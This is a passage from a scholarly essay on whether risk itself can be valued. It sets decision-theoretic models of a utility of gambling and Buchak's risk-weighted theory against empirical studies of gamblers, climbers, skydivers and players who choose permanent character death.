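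Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, thought that people had often misinterpreted utilities because they overlooked that expected utility theory leaves out a liking for the gamble itself. In a later paper that Le Menestrel discusses, Harsanyi says that the theory covers only "outcome-oriented attitudes", and he calls a liking for the gamble a process utility.

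Two people at a school fair might each buy a raffle ticket for a hamper. One wants the hamper and would sell her ticket for a fair share of its price. The other enjoys waiting for the draw with her friends and would refuse to sell. Harsanyi's distinction lets us describe the second woman without saying she is mistaken about the hamper's value. It doesn't settle whether she has good reason to enjoy the draw, or how much of the hamper's value she should give up for it.

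### A bonus for gambling

Diecidue and colleagues tried to model a taste for gambling precisely, using one function to value things a person gets for certain and another to value the prizes in a gamble. A gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes, as usual, but a prize may count for more or less in a gamble than it would as a sure thing. The difference is the utility of gambling, which is positive for people who like to gamble and negative for people who don't.

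The change from certainty to risk is sudden in this model, since even a one-in-a-million chance of a slightly different prize turns a sure thing into a gamble. Diecidue and colleagues find this psychologically plausible because they think even a very small risk sets off new emotions and makes people judge their options differently.

Much of the evidence for a sudden change concerns people who dislike gambling. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices. In the first, people choose between a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Many take the chance of $5 million. In the second, they choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people take the certain $1 million.

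Expected utility theory rules out this combination. The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89 per cent chance of $1 million replaces an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both options. Making the same change to both options should not affect which one is better.

Diecidue and colleagues can explain the switch by assuming that prizes in a gamble count for 5 per cent less than sure things. In their example, a person with $10,000 in the bank prefers the chance of $5 million in the first choice, because she values it at 0.59 and the alternative at 0.48. In the second choice, she prefers the certain million, which she values at 4.62, to the gamble, which she values at 4.49. But on the same figures, she would also prefer a certain $1 million to a coin toss between $1.1 million and $1.2 million, although either result of the toss would leave her richer.

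Someone who likes gambling makes the opposite mistake. Suppose she adds a bonus of 5 to the value of any gamble. She can have 100 for certain, or a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of 99. The gamble's prizes average 99.99, so with the bonus she values it at 104.99 and prefers it to the certain 100, even though it can never give her more than 100 and sometimes gives her less. She would even prefer a coin toss between 96 and 97, which she values at 101.5, to a certain 100.

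Her choices break a rule that economists call stochastic dominance. Under this rule, replacing one of the prizes in an option with a better one, without changing the probabilities, should not make the option worse. Diecidue and colleagues prove that in their model, nobody can follow this rule and have any taste for gambling, apart from an adjustment to the very best and worst outcomes that does not affect choices.

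The proof compares a certain 100 with a gamble that almost always gives 100 but has a tiny chance of giving 101. The gamble never gives less, so it must be worth at least as much as the certain 100. As the chance of 101 shrinks towards zero, the gamble's value approaches the value of 100 as a prize in a gamble. So 100 must be worth at least as much in a gamble as it is for certain. If the tiny chance is of 99 instead, the same reasoning shows that 100 can't be worth more in a gamble than it is for certain. The two values must be equal, so there can be no bonus or penalty for gambling itself.

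Some real gamblers break the rule. Diecidue and colleagues mention people in casinos who put the same stake on odd and even in a single spin of roulette. They get back what they staked unless the ball lands on zero, when they lose everything. If playing is worth £1 to such a person and she puts £*X* on each side, the spin is worth £(1 − 2*X*/37) to her. That is about 95 pence if she puts £1 on each side, and about minus 8 pence if she puts £20.

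A gambler who gets a fixed bonus for gambling, whatever the stakes, does best by betting as little as the casino allows. A climber with the same bonus could collect it by tossing a coin for a penny and then climb above a net. *The Utility of Gambling* (Conlisk, 1993) showed that adding a tiny utility of gambling to a cautious person's preferences could explain why she makes small bets and buys tickets in big lotteries while still insuring her house. A pleasure that small may be enough to explain why Pascal's card player gambles, but it would hardly persuade someone to accept a one in two hundred chance of death.

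Diecidue and colleagues doubt that people choose an option that is obviously worse. But if the woman with the bonus of 5 avoids worse options only when they are obvious, her preferences may form a cycle. She prefers the gamble between 100 and 99, which scores 104.99, to a toss between 90 and 109, which scores 104.5. She prefers the toss to a certain 100. But when she compares the certain 100 with the gamble between 100 and 99, she notices that the gamble can't give her more than 100 and might give her less, so she takes the certain 100.

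### Counting the gamble as part of the outcome

An obvious reply is that a roulette player gets the excitement of watching the wheel for her money, just as a cinemagoer gets a film for her £10, and nobody calls the cinemagoer irrational. "100 after a gamble" and "100 for certain" are therefore different outcomes, and the player may prefer the first.

The reply works in the example. If the excitement of gambling is worth 5, the prizes in the gamble are really worth 105 and 104. Ordinary expected utility theory then gives the gamble a value of 0.99 × 105 + 0.01 × 104 = 104.99, as before. But choosing the gamble no longer breaks any rule, because both prizes are better than the certain 100, which comes without the excitement.

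But if people can redescribe outcomes however they like, they can justify any preferences. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. He will pay a penny to swap his juice for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for the juice he started with. He could say that tea chosen over coffee is a different outcome from tea turned down for juice. That would make his preferences consistent, but he would still lose three pence a round.

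Diecidue and colleagues make a similar point about the utility of gambling. If its size can vary with the pair of options a person is comparing, we can choose the sizes afterwards to fit any choices she made, even if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1967 that this approach makes no testable predictions.

To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome has proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in excitement meets this condition because it is reasonable to prefer an exciting evening to a dull one. The man with the drinks probably can't explain why it is reasonable to like tea less when the alternative was juice.

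Broome's condition rules out bad excuses only if we already know which preferences are reasonable. The climber says it is better to come home from a face where a fall would have killed her than from the same face with a hidden net below. The condition treats these as two different outcomes only if it is reasonable to care about danger that changed nothing she did or felt. So it does not settle the earlier disagreement about the hidden net, and Marschak can't call the climber irrational without taking a side in that disagreement.

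Le Menestrel has a different objection to treating the gamble as part of the outcome. Expected utility theory is supposed to cover every combination of outcomes and probabilities, including getting an outcome for certain. It would therefore need a utility for getting "a million after gambling" for certain. But that option could not exist, because someone who was certain to get the million did not gamble for it.

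He prefers to leave expected utility theory unchanged and rank processes separately. In his model, a person chooses a process together with its prospects, meaning the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If one option's process and prospects are both at least as good as another's, she should rank it at least as high. So if she picks the option with worse prospects, she must prefer its process. Marschak's climber picks a 95 per cent chance of survival over certain survival, which shows that she likes risky climbing more than safe climbing.

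The model also explains why she is careful. In its simplest form, it distinguishes only between gambling and not gambling, so climbs with survival chances of 95 and 80 per cent count as the same process, and she should choose the safer one. By the same reasoning, she should prefer 99 per cent to 95, 99.9 to 99, and so on without end, but still like certain survival less than any of these. No climb would be best for her, because she would always prefer a slightly safer one that still carried some risk.

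Someone who loves danger presumably cares how much of it there is. Suppose coming home has a utility of 1,000 and dying 0, and that danger adds 60 to the value of a climb with a 5 per cent chance of death and 100 to one with a 20 per cent chance. The safe climb is then worth 1,000, the moderately dangerous one 950 + 60, or 1,010, and the very dangerous one 800 + 100, or 900. These are the preferences Marschak described. But the only basis for the values of 60 and 100 is the preferences they are meant to explain. Diecidue and colleagues warn that if the value of gambling can vary freely from one gamble to another, such a model fits almost any set of preferences that isn't circular.

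The explanation would be informative only if we could measure the value of danger in some choices and use it to predict others. For example, if the climber values a 5 per cent risk at 60 on one face, we could predict how much extra safety it would take for her to choose a similar face with a net.

### Buchak's theory and the spread of outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak lets rational people differ in their attitudes to risk without giving gambling any value of its own. Take a gamble with two outcomes, and let *w* be the utility of the worse one, *b* the utility of the better one and *p* the probability of the better one. On her theory, the gamble is worth

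*w* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *w*).

A person is sure of getting at least *w*, and the rest of the formula is what she adds for the chance of doing better. The function *r* is the weight she gives that chance. It is 0 when the chance is zero, 1 when the better outcome is certain, and never falls as the chance increases. If *r*(*p*) is *p*, the formula gives the same answer as expected utility theory.

Suppose a cautious woman and a bold woman are considering a coin toss that yields either 0 or 100. The cautious woman's *r*(*p*) is *p*², so the toss is worth 0.25 × 100, or 25, to her, and she would swap it for a certain 30. The bold woman's *r*(*p*) is the square root of *p*, so the toss is worth about 71 to her, and she would turn down a certain 70. They agree on how good each outcome is but disagree about how far a chance of the better outcome makes up for a chance of the worse one.

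The bold woman likes a wide spread of outcomes because it gives her a chance of a very high one, and she tolerates the danger of a very low one. A toss between 40 and 60 is worth only about 54 to her, less than a toss between 0 and 100, though both have the same average. But if someone offered to replace the 0 in the second toss with 50, she would accept at once, even though this would halve the spread.

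Suppose that she is the climber in Marschak's example, with a utility of 1,000 for coming home and 0 for dying. A safe climb is worth 1,000 to her, one with a 95 per cent chance of survival about 975, and one with an 80 per cent chance about 894. The danger troubles her less than it would the cautious woman, but she still wants as little danger as possible. No other *r* would change the order, because *r* never falls as her chance of survival rises.

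Buchak's formula also can't favour the gamble between 100 and 99 over a certain 100. The bold woman values the gamble at about 99.995. Someone could add a bonus for gambling to the formula, but this would lead to the same kind of mistake as before, because Diecidue and colleagues show that their result about dominance extends to rank-dependent utility, an economic theory with the same mathematical form.

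### What each view costs

The view that people want the feeling fits expected utility theory most easily. Excitement happens to the climber, so it can be part of an outcome. Both her excitement and her survival could be certain above the hidden net, so Le Menestrel's objection does not apply to feelings. However, we need to know what a person felt before we can infer her utilities from her behaviour, since two climbs with the same odds may feel very different.

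A real win can be part of an outcome too, because reaching the top by one's own skill is a different event from arriving by helicopter. Whether someone could be certain of a real win depends on what winning requires. If the task only has to be hard for people in general, a great violinist who is certain to play a piece that almost nobody else can play is certain to win. If there has to be a real chance that she herself will lose, as Yudkowsky thinks, nobody can be certain of a win, and someone who defends valuing real wins faces the same difficulty as someone who loves danger.

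The view that danger is part of the good can also fit the theory, if "home after a climb that could have killed her" counts as an outcome. The earlier calculation, in which danger added a value *d* to a completed climb, already depended on this. Otherwise, the unprotected climb differs from the climb above the hidden net only in that a fall ends in death instead of rescue, so choosing it would break the rule of dominance. The climber therefore has to show that it is reasonable to care about what could have happened, and either answer Le Menestrel's objection or follow him in ranking processes separately.

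Someone who specifically wants to risk a permanent loss faces a similar problem. Expected utility theory can distinguish a death that a backup would reverse from one that nothing could, because they are different outcomes and can have different utilities. But a rafter who would rather not have a secret backup is choosing the same trip with a worse result if she dies. That violates the rule of dominance, unless a safe return is worth more to her when her death would have been final.

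The lottery offered to the climber is harder to defend, because drawing a ticket is like staying at home with an added chance of dying. The theory can count suspense as part of the outcome, if that is what she wants. But if she wants the risk itself, she must claim that surviving the draw is better than staying alive without drawing, even if she felt nothing as she drew. We could assign a higher utility to surviving the draw, but under Broome's condition she would first have to give a reason for preferring it.

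## What gambling shows: do the stakes have to be real?

Pascal claimed that a card player would be bored if he weren't playing for money. Psychologists have since tested this idea in several experiments, which compare gamblers who can lose money with gamblers who can't by measuring their heart rates and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

### Blackjack for money and for points

Anderson and Brown (1984), in *Real and laboratory gambling, sensation‐seeking and arousal*, recorded the heart rates of students and experienced gamblers playing blackjack in real and artificial casinos. The average increase over the resting rate differed significantly between the two settings, so they doubted that laboratory gambling is a good model of real gambling. Blaszczynski, Winter and McConaghy (1986), in *Plasma Endorphin Levels in Pathological Gambling*, give the average increase in the real casino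 as 23.1 beats a minute and add that half of the twelve gamblers named excitement as their main reason for gambling. But a real casino also has crowds and noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the money.

Meyer and colleagues (2000) varied only the stake in *Casino gambling increases heart rate and salivary cortisol in regular gamblers*. Ten men played blackjack in a casino, with their own money in one session and for points in another. After half an hour of playing for money, their heart rates and cortisol had both risen. Their heart rates stayed high. Their cortisol was higher still after an hour, then fell back to the level of the points session once they stopped.

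*Cortisol and Heart Rate Measures during Casino Gambling in Relation to Impulsivity* (Krueger, Schedlowski and Meyer, 2005) reports the same comparison with 29 men over 90 minutes. Heart rate and cortisol were again higher when the men played for money. Meyer worked on both studies and both tested only men, so a replication by other researchers that included women would be more convincing.

Competition alone may not have the same effect on cortisol. In *Acute cardiovascular, autonomic and endocrine responses to a one-hour competitive esports session*, players had less cortisol in their saliva after an hour of competitive video games than before it. Their cortisol also fell in the control condition, when they did not play.

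A study of women playing slot machines had a different result. In *Physiological effects of slot play in women*, Yucha, Bernhard and Prato (2007) measured 23 women who gambled with their own money in a casino. Twelve women also played in a casino laboratory with no money at stake. Heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate rose in both places, with no significant difference between them. With only twelve women in one condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but playing without money at stake clearly had some effect on these women.

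Some of that effect may come from movement, which Coventry and Norman (1997) controlled for in *Arousal, sensation seeking and frequency of gambling in off-course horse racing bettors*. Movement could explain why a player's heart speeds up when she has nothing to lose, but it is less likely to explain why the men's hearts beat faster when they played the same card game for money.

Heart rate is also an imperfect guide to what a player feels. Diskin, Hodgins and Skitch (2003), in *Psychophysiological and Subjective Responses of a Community Sample of Video Lottery Gamblers*, tested 30 people in a gambling lounge and in a laboratory. The players had higher heart rates and reported more arousal in the lounge, but their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, was the same in both places. Across the group, reported arousal did not correlate with either physical measure.

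The evidence therefore suggests that real money makes blackjack more arousing, at least for men who already gamble, and that some games arouse people without it. The samples were small, and little evidence has been added since. Pangborn, Zhang and Balodis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Stress Physiology in Gambling Disorder and Problem Gambling*, found only eighteen studies to review, and these most often used stressful tasks or risky decisions rather than ordinary gambling.

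### The chance of winning and the exposure to loss

Playing for points removes the chance of winning money along with the chance of losing it. An experiment published in 2008 came closer to separating the two chances. The researchers showed a videotaped horse race to 243 male student gamblers. Some only watched and some picked a horse without betting. The rest bet $1 for a chance of winning $2, $7 or $15.

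Betting raised the students' heart rates and their reported excitement, especially when the prize was larger and among those who won. The researchers obtained similar results with 200 women. Every bettor risked one dollar, so the greater excitement of the students betting for $15 did not come from having more to lose.

The dollar may still have added something. A possible loss could add to excitement without being attractive in itself if suspense is measured, as described earlier, by the average squared change in what a person expects. Suppose a fair coin decides each of these gambles.

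| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected result | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ticket with a small prize | Win £10 | Nothing | £5 | 25 |
| Bet | Win £10 | Lose £10 | £0 | 100 |
| Free ticket with a large prize | Win £20 | Nothing | £10 | 100 |

The bet is more suspenseful than the £10 ticket because a loss is possible, but doubling the ticket's prize adds just as much suspense. A player might still find the bet more exciting than the £20 ticket, since losing £10 may hurt more than winning £10 pleases. To show that she values exposure to loss, she would have to choose the bet for some reason other than extra excitement, even though the £20 ticket would leave her £10 better off than the bet would, whichever way the coin lands. None of these experiments offered that choice.

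Surveys of gamblers' motives don't show whether people value the risk of loss. Binde (2013), in *Why People Gamble*, describes an American study of four forms of gambling that identified money, excitement, social interaction, escape from problems and self-esteem as motives. A Korean study of casino gambling found socialising and learning, challenge, escape and winning. Exposure to loss is on neither list, but respondents can't report a motive that a questionnaire doesn't ask about.

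### Whether believing in the stake is enough

In the race experiment, the students watched a race that was already over, and the researchers had randomly assigned each of them to win or lose. A student assigned to lose could not win, however well his horse seemed to be running. But he didn't know this, so he could still be excited, just as the climber above the hidden net can be afraid without being in danger.

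Modern slot machines can also make a loss look like a win. A player can bet £1 across many lines at once and win back 20 pence on one of them. The machine then flashes lights and plays music, although she has lost 80 pence. Dixon and colleagues (2010) found that such losses aroused 40 novice players about as much as real wins did. If players wanted only excitement, they could get it even when they lost money.

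In the comparisons between money and points, no researchers deceived players about the stake. A researcher could tell players that worthless chips were worth £100. If their hearts beat as fast as when the chips really had that value, this would be good evidence that excitement requires only belief in a stake.

It would not show that players want only to believe the stakes are real. A player who learned that they weren't might feel that she had never really gambled. We can't tell from her heart rate during the game whether she would have this complaint, or whether it would be reasonable.

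### Near-misses, wanting and liking

A near-miss on a slot machine is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as the winning symbol stopping one place from the line where it would pay. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) studied the effect of near-misses on people who had nothing to lose. Forty volunteers played a machine with two reels of six pictures. On some turns the player chose a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer chose it. The player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same picture, and nothing otherwise.

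One turn in six was a win, two in six were near-misses, and three in six were clear misses. When players had chosen the picture themselves, they rated near-misses as less pleasant than clear misses, but near-misses made them want to keep playing more than clear misses did. When the computer had chosen, near-misses did not increase their wish to play. Players also thought they were more likely to win when they chose, although their choice did not affect the odds.

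Clark and colleagues suggest that near-misses mislead people because they are informative in games of skill. An archer whose arrows land just outside the bullseye has reason to think she is improving. A slot-machine player may treat a near-miss the same way, even though it doesn't help predict her next turn. If so, part of the machine's appeal may be the prospect of a real win through her own skill, which the machine cannot offer.

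Money isn't essential to this effect either. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* reports an experiment with a puzzle game that pays no cash prizes. Players' hearts beat faster in the last 30 seconds before a win or a near-miss than before an ordinary loss, and near-misses increased their frustration and their urge to keep playing.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull to pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. People usually want what they like, but someone looking at her phone at two in the morning may want to see the next post without having enjoyed the last twenty. The players in Clark and colleagues' study fit this distinction, because a result they liked less made them want to play more. But they rated single turns, and may still have enjoyed the game as a whole, as many people enjoy a tennis match that includes a missed match point.

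Even a game for points can make people want to gamble. In *Assessing post-cue exposure craving and its association with amount wagered*, players reported more craving to gamble after computerised blackjack for points, whether they had won or lost. Those with stronger cravings tended to bet more real money in a later task.

### Dopamine and uncertainty

Clark and colleagues also scanned the brains of fifteen other volunteers while they played. Near-misses produced more activity than clear misses in parts of the brain that also responded to wins, including the ventral striatum, an area involved in processing rewards. The volunteers outside the scanner had rated near-misses as less pleasant than clear misses, so this activity doesn't prove that people enjoy them.

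A similar mistake is possible with uncertainty. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* describes an experiment that Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz published in 2003. They recorded the activity of nerve cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Two monkeys saw pictures that signalled a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of a drop of fruit juice two seconds later. While the monkeys waited, the cells' activity gradually increased, and it increased most when the chance was 50 per cent.

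The cells' activity therefore followed roughly the same pattern as the economists' measure of suspense, which is highest at even odds and zero when the result is certain. This might suggest that brains reward animals for gambling.

But the monkeys never chose between a gamble and a sure thing, so they could not show a preference for uncertainty. They licked more in anticipation as the chance of juice rose, which suggests they expected more from a certain drop than from an uncertain one. They also risked nothing they already had, since the worst outcome was getting no juice.

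The signal may not represent uncertainty. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) starts from the widely supported idea that dopamine cells respond to errors in predicting reward. They fire faster when things go better than expected and slower when they go worse. Because the cells normally fire slowly, they have much more room to speed up than to slow down. At even odds, good and bad surprises are equally common, but the increases in firing outweigh the decreases when researchers average many trials. As the animal learns, these errors also affect the cells before the juice arrives. The average can therefore rise steadily towards that moment even if the cells do not track uncertainty on any single trial.

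Researchers have found a related pattern in people playing the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from decks that differ in how well they pay over time. According to *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine*, dopamine release among people with gambling disorder was highest in those who chose the better decks sometimes, rather than rarely or usually. This could mean that uncertain results strongly affect people with the disorder, but it doesn't show that they think uncertainty is worth having.

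Even a signal that tracked uncertainty might only help an animal pay attention or learn. Sirens make drivers alert, but that doesn't show that drivers value sirens. If researchers let the monkeys choose between half a drop for certain and an even chance of a whole drop, and they consistently chose the gamble, that still wouldn't prove they liked uncertainty. They might simply value a whole drop more than twice as much as half a drop.

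### What compulsive gamblers value

The distinction between wanting and liking leaves out a person's judgement about whether something is worth having. A smoker may want a cigarette, enjoy it and still wish she had never started. People who gamble compulsively are often in a similar position, so their bets are poor evidence of what they value.

Blaszczynski and colleagues studied 39 people who were seeking therapy to reduce their gambling. All of them were gambling more than half their weekly income, fifteen had debts of between $14,000 and $60,000, and three had embezzled more than $27,000. Their decision to seek help suggests that they valued gambling less than their bets alone would imply. It doesn't show that they saw no value in gambling, because some of them might have been happy to continue if it had cost them less.

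Horse bettors and machine players also seemed to get different things from gambling. In Blaszczynski's clinical experience, people who bet on horses often put off hearing the result of a race to prolong the excitement. Players of poker machines, as slot machines are called in Australia, more often described "psychic or emotional escape" and became oblivious to their daily problems. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll has also written about machine gamblers who play more to stay absorbed than to win.

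A player who wants absorption can use her winnings to play for longer, but she may not care about triumph or danger. If a free machine absorbed her just as well, she would have no reason to pay for one. If it didn't, the money might be holding her attention, as Hume thought a stake does. Yucha and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that stakes matter less on slot machines than in blackjack. But their slot machine players were women and the blackjack players were men, so the type of game may not explain the difference.

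The psychoanalyst Edmund Bergler claimed that gamblers unconsciously want to lose, which would explain why they keep playing games that cost them money. But on a machine that pays back an average of 85 pence for every pound, someone who makes 500 bets of £1 will lose £75 on average, whatever she wants. Psychoanalysts also mainly meet gamblers who are in trouble, and rarely those who lose a little each month and enjoy themselves.

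Gamblers' reactions to winning don't support Bergler either. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* describes reliable increases in heart rate and skin conductance after wins, and the students in the race experiment were more excited when they won. Bergler's defenders could say that this excitement hides a wish to lose, but they would then need to say what a gambler without the wish would do differently. Losing on an ordinary machine isn't evidence of the wish, though knowingly choosing the worse of two otherwise identical machines would be some evidence of it.

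Even if Bergler were right that gamblers want to lose, they would not value risk. Someone who wants to lose £100 could give it away, and the chance of winning would be a drawback.

### Losses that players hope to win back

We can't learn much about permanent loss from experiments with money, because researchers can't ethically ask people to risk ruin. The bets in the race experiment were $1, and Blaszczynski and colleagues asked horse-race gamblers to bet only $2 to $10. Even the men who played blackjack with their own money were probably risking sums most of them could earn again. No experiment described here compared recoverable losses with permanent ones.

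Outside the laboratory, gamblers lose homes and marriages that they may never get back. But they often reach that point by chasing their losses, which means betting more in the hope of recovering what they have lost. A man who bets his rent to win back last week's wages takes a greater risk of ruin because he doesn't want his earlier loss to be permanent.

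## What people do when danger can be removed

Outside the laboratory, some people take serious risks even though a safer version of the same activity is available. Someone who climbs a rock face alone without a rope could have used one. Players of the online game *World of Warcraft* can choose between a version in which dead characters come back to life and one in which they don't.

### What climbers say about risk

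*Motivations for mountain climbing* (Lockwood, 2011) reports four studies of active climbers. In the first, with 232 climbers, beliefs about risk were the weakest of four predictors of how favourably people viewed climbing. In the second, 207 people associated clearly different levels of challenge, risk and enjoyment with eight types of climbing. The third traced how the motives of 205 climbers depended on one another, and risk seemed less important than researchers had thought. In the last, 37 climbers discussed the popular opinion that risk is what motivates them.

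Lockwood concludes that risk matters to climbers mainly through its connection with their other motives. She suggests it is a "facilitator", something they need to satisfy those motives. A facilitator could have either instrumental or constitutive value, so her findings are compatible with Ebert and Robertson's claim that risk is part of what makes climbing good.

Surveys can also mix climbers who have removed the danger with climbers who haven't. Eric Brymer, who studies extreme sports, told Scienceline (2009) that researchers often don't distinguish hard climbing without ropes from easy climbing with them. He therefore studies only sports in which a mistake could cause severe injury or death.

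Brymer and Schweitzer (2013), in *Extreme sports are good for your health*, examined how 15 extreme sports participants experience fear. The participants described intense fear, although researchers often assume that such people feel none. They also talked about how they managed the fear and how it had changed them. Fifteen people are too few to show how common these experiences are. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that extreme sports improved people's relationship with nature, and suggested that the sports might develop courage and humility.

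*Motivation and disinhibition in elite ice climbers* reports interviews with climbers who had made difficult first ascents. They saw the risk of a bold ascent as a challenge to manage, but they also felt a need for thrills and intense experiences.

### How skydivers and mountaineers differ

Psychologists have often explained participation in dangerous sports by sensation seeking, a desire for varied and intense experiences. Barlow (2012), in *The motives for participation in high-risk sport*, objects that the standard questionnaire includes statements such as "I would like to try parachute jumping". A skydiver who agrees with that confirms that she wants to skydive but doesn't explain why.

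Barlow helped develop a new questionnaire in which people rate statements from 1 to 7 about how they feel before, during and after their sport. The statements cover intense sensations, dealing with emotions, and agency, a person's sense of being in control of her life (for example, "While participating, I am in charge").

Barlow compared 35 skydivers, 28 mountaineers and 28 people who played sports with a low risk of death. The skydivers had made at least 24 jumps in the previous year, and the mountaineers usually spent at least 15 days a year on expeditions. As Barlow expected, skydivers reported a greater need for sensation before their sport, more sensation during it and more satisfaction of that need afterwards than either other group.

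Barlow also expected mountaineers to report more trouble with their emotions and less control over their everyday lives, but the groups did not differ significantly. After adjusting for differences in sensation, Barlow found that both mountaineers and skydivers reported more agency and more regulation of emotion during their sport than the low-risk group. Mountaineers and skydivers did not differ significantly from each other, but with only 28 mountaineers, Barlow could have missed real differences. In a further study, mountaineers stood out most for expecting more of themselves in handling emotions and taking control.

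*Great expectations* (2013), which Barlow wrote with Tim Woodman and Lew Hardy, concludes that skydiving is strongly associated with sensation seeking, and mountaineering with emotion regulation and agency. The comparison in the thesis supports the claim about skydivers better than the one about mountaineers.

Woodman explains the difference in Medical Xpress' *Different motivations for high-risk activities revealed for the first time* (2013). He says that mountaineers often feel less in control of their emotions in everyday life than on a mountain, and that controlling fear there helps them at home. Barlow adds that fear of a definite danger may be easier to handle than vague anxiety. Willegers, Woodman and Tilley studied several kinds of climbing in *Emotion regulation in high-risk sport* (2022) and also concluded that such activities can help people who struggle to manage their emotions.

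If this is right, a mountaineer needs a danger that she believes in and feels able to control, so a safety net she didn't know about would not reduce the benefit to her. Barlow notes that mountaineers try to avoid an adrenaline rush because it usually means they have lost control, as in an avalanche. Apter's idea of a protective frame suggests the same.

People may not know their own motives, or may not want to admit them. For this reason, Barlow avoided statements beginning "I participate because", and used online questionnaires partly because people disclose more in them. But how people feel before, during and after an activity doesn't show why they do it. A woman may always feel calm after church and still go only because her mother expects it.

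Climbers' choices are a useful check on what they say. Ebert and Robertson describe Nick Colton's distinction between conquerors, who pursue a goal, and connoisseurs, who climb less risky routes within their ability and care more about movement and scenery. They think most mountaineers are sometimes one and sometimes the other. If so, many people who accept great danger on one climb happily do without it on another.

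### Taking more risk when protected

People sometimes take more risks when they are protected, which can look like a desire for danger. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk near a target level. A driver with better brakes might drive faster until she was in as much danger as before.

Even if people behave this way, the target may be only the amount of risk they will tolerate. When a faster train line opens, some commuters move further from the city to get a bigger house and spend as long on the train as before, even though they don't want a long journey.

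A climber who wants only harder climbs may also take more risk when she has a net. Suppose she can choose among three routes. The table below shows the value of completing each one. She loses 5,000 if she falls without a net and 10 if she falls into one. The last two columns show the value multiplied by her chance of completing the route, minus the expected loss from a fall.

| Route | Chance of a fall | Value if completed | Worth without a net | Worth with a net |
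|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Hard | 1 in 100 | 20 | −30 | 20 |
| Very hard | 1 in 5 | 40 | −968 | 30 |

She should choose the easy route without a net and the very hard route with one, even though she is 200 times as likely to fall on the hard route. Danger has no value in this calculation. The hard route is better, and the net reduces the harm of a fall enough to make that route worth attempting.

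Wilde's theory predicts that the total harm she risks will return to its old level. In the example, her expected harm from falling drops from 5 to 2. If falling into the net hurt more, with a harm of 40, the very hard route would still be her best choice, but her expected harm would be 8. Someone who wants only performance can therefore end up risking less harm than before, more, or about the same.

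The theory also requires people to know their risk fairly well. Ebert and Robertson point out that few people, even among mountaineers, study accident statistics, and that a vivid or easily remembered disaster can make an activity seem more dangerous than it is. So a climber who tried to keep her risk constant might keep only her impression of it constant, and she could not adjust to a net hidden from her.

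The target is also hard to observe. If drivers had fewer fatal accidents after their cars became safer, a defender of the theory could say that the drivers' target had fallen. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the target before the change and show that it stayed the same afterward.

Skydiving could provide a better test than the climber's net. An automatic opening device releases a parachute if a skydiver is still falling fast near the ground. It protects her if she fails to open her parachute, but not if she crashes while landing under an open one. Because the device doesn't make a risky landing any safer, it gives a skydiver who cares only about performance no new reason to attempt one. But a skydiver with a fixed limit on her total risk could land faster without exceeding it, because the device lowers her risk earlier in the jump.

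If fewer skydivers died with unopened parachutes after such devices spread, but more died while landing, that would fit Wilde's theory. The increase in landing deaths could also have come from faster parachutes becoming popular at the same time. Researchers would need to compare deaths per jump among people with similar experience and similar parachutes, some with the device and some without. Even a perfect match with Wilde's prediction would not show whether skydivers liked the danger or only tolerated it.

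In all these cases people know they are protected, like the climber who knows about the net, but they are also free to attempt something harder. To learn whether they want danger, we have to see whether they refuse protection when the task stays the same.

### Why some climbers refuse bolts

The dispute over bolts comes closer to that choice. A bolt is a metal anchor fixed in a hole drilled in the rock. Climbers can clip a rope to it so that the rope catches them if they fall. Ebert and Robertson note that sport climbing, which relies on bolts, has a low risk of injury and death even though it often involves quite long falls.

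Adding bolts to a route that people have climbed without them resembles putting up the known net. A climber who objects seems to prefer the riskier climb, but she may object because bolts make it easier. Without them, she has to find places for her own protection and hold on while she fits it. With enough bolts, a person could even build a ladder up a blank wall that nobody had been able to climb, so no wall would be impossible. A climber who dislikes bolts because they remove the difficulty wants a real win.

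Others care about style. They think climbers should leave the rock as they found it, or climb a route on the same terms as the people who climbed it first. They might object to a drilled hole for the same reason they would object to someone carving her name beside it. Messner was instead talking about danger when he remarked that traditional mountaineering is an art only because death is possible.

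Changing the protection could separate these reasons. Imagine an anchor that catches a climber as safely as a bolt does but leaves no mark, and a rule against pulling or resting on it. If a climber no longer objects, she was worried about the rock or about unfair help. If she still objects, she may want the danger, or she may want only the fear, which knowing about the anchors would reduce.

People who like bolts on climbing routes can argue that anyone who wants danger is free to leave them unclipped. A climber who does so is no safer in a fall than if the bolts weren't there, but she can change her mind halfway up and clip one within reach. If she still wants the bolts removed, she wants a climb she can't easily escape, as well as one on which she could die.

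A climber might want the safety bolts removed from a route because having them there tests her resolve not to use them. Smokers ask friends to hide their cigarettes for a similar reason. But removing the bolts also takes them away from everyone else, including people who would enjoy climbing the same rock safely. Her taste for danger doesn't explain why they should have to face it too.

### A game in which characters have one life

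In the Hardcore version of *World of Warcraft*, a character has only one life, so death is permanent. MeinMMO's *WoW Hardcore* says the game is not particularly hard in itself, but one small mistake can destroy days or weeks of play. Since players can choose the ordinary version instead, their choice resembles the one between the unprotected climb and the known net, with much less at stake.

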